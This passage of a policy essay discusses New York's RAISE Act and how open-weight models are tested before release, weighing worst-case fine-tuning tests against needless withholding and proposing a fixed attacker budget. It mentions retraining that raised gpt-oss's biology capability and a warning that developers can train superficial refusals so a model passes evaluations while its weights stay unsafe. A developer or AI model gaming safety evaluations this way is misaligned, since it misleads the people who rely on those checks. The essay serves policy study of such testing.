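New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to test whether modifying a model could increase the risk of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of that text with an approach based on California's. The law now relies mainly on published safety frameworks from developers above the same revenue threshold, and gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents. As in California, the developer's own framework largely determines whether anyone tests a retrained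 copy.

### Speculative harms and missed capabilities

Worst-case testing could block useful releases because of harms that may never happen, since enough training can give almost any large model some dangerous skill. The strongest actor in Tse and colleagues' framework has resources comparable to a developer's and could do much of this without the new weights. Withholding a model because of that actor may prevent little harm while everyone else loses the benefits.

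Businesses stress the benefits of open weights. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In a letter published in August, Microsoft (2026) makes a similar case about distillation, arguing for targeted legal remedies against unlawful copying instead of sweeping limits on a useful technique. Both have a commercial interest in access, as closed laboratories do in restrictions, but either side could still be right about the risks.

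However, a bad result in a worst-case test need not stop a release. Tse and colleagues also compare a model with what people can already use, and ask for much lighter checks on models well behind the leading closed ones. But they acknowledge that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison of this kind. Without one, a developer might withhold a model because of an alarming score even though releasing it would change very little.

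Testing only the published version can understate a model's risk. It would have missed what gpt-oss could do in biology after retraining. Casper and colleagues warn that it also encourages superficial safeguards, because a developer can improve the results by training the model to refuse without making the weights any safer. A base model may also pass because it looks incompetent until somebody writes a better prompt.

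*Beyond the Binary* argues that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that we may learn that a model is too dangerous only after its release. That is a good reason to test models before release, but by itself it could justify withholding any model. Developers could reduce the risk of both late discovery and needless withholding by fixing the attacker's budget in advance, for example at one week of work and \$10,000 of computing power. They would then try prompts and fine-tuning within that budget on both the base version and the best models already available. No law or framework discussed here sets such a budget.
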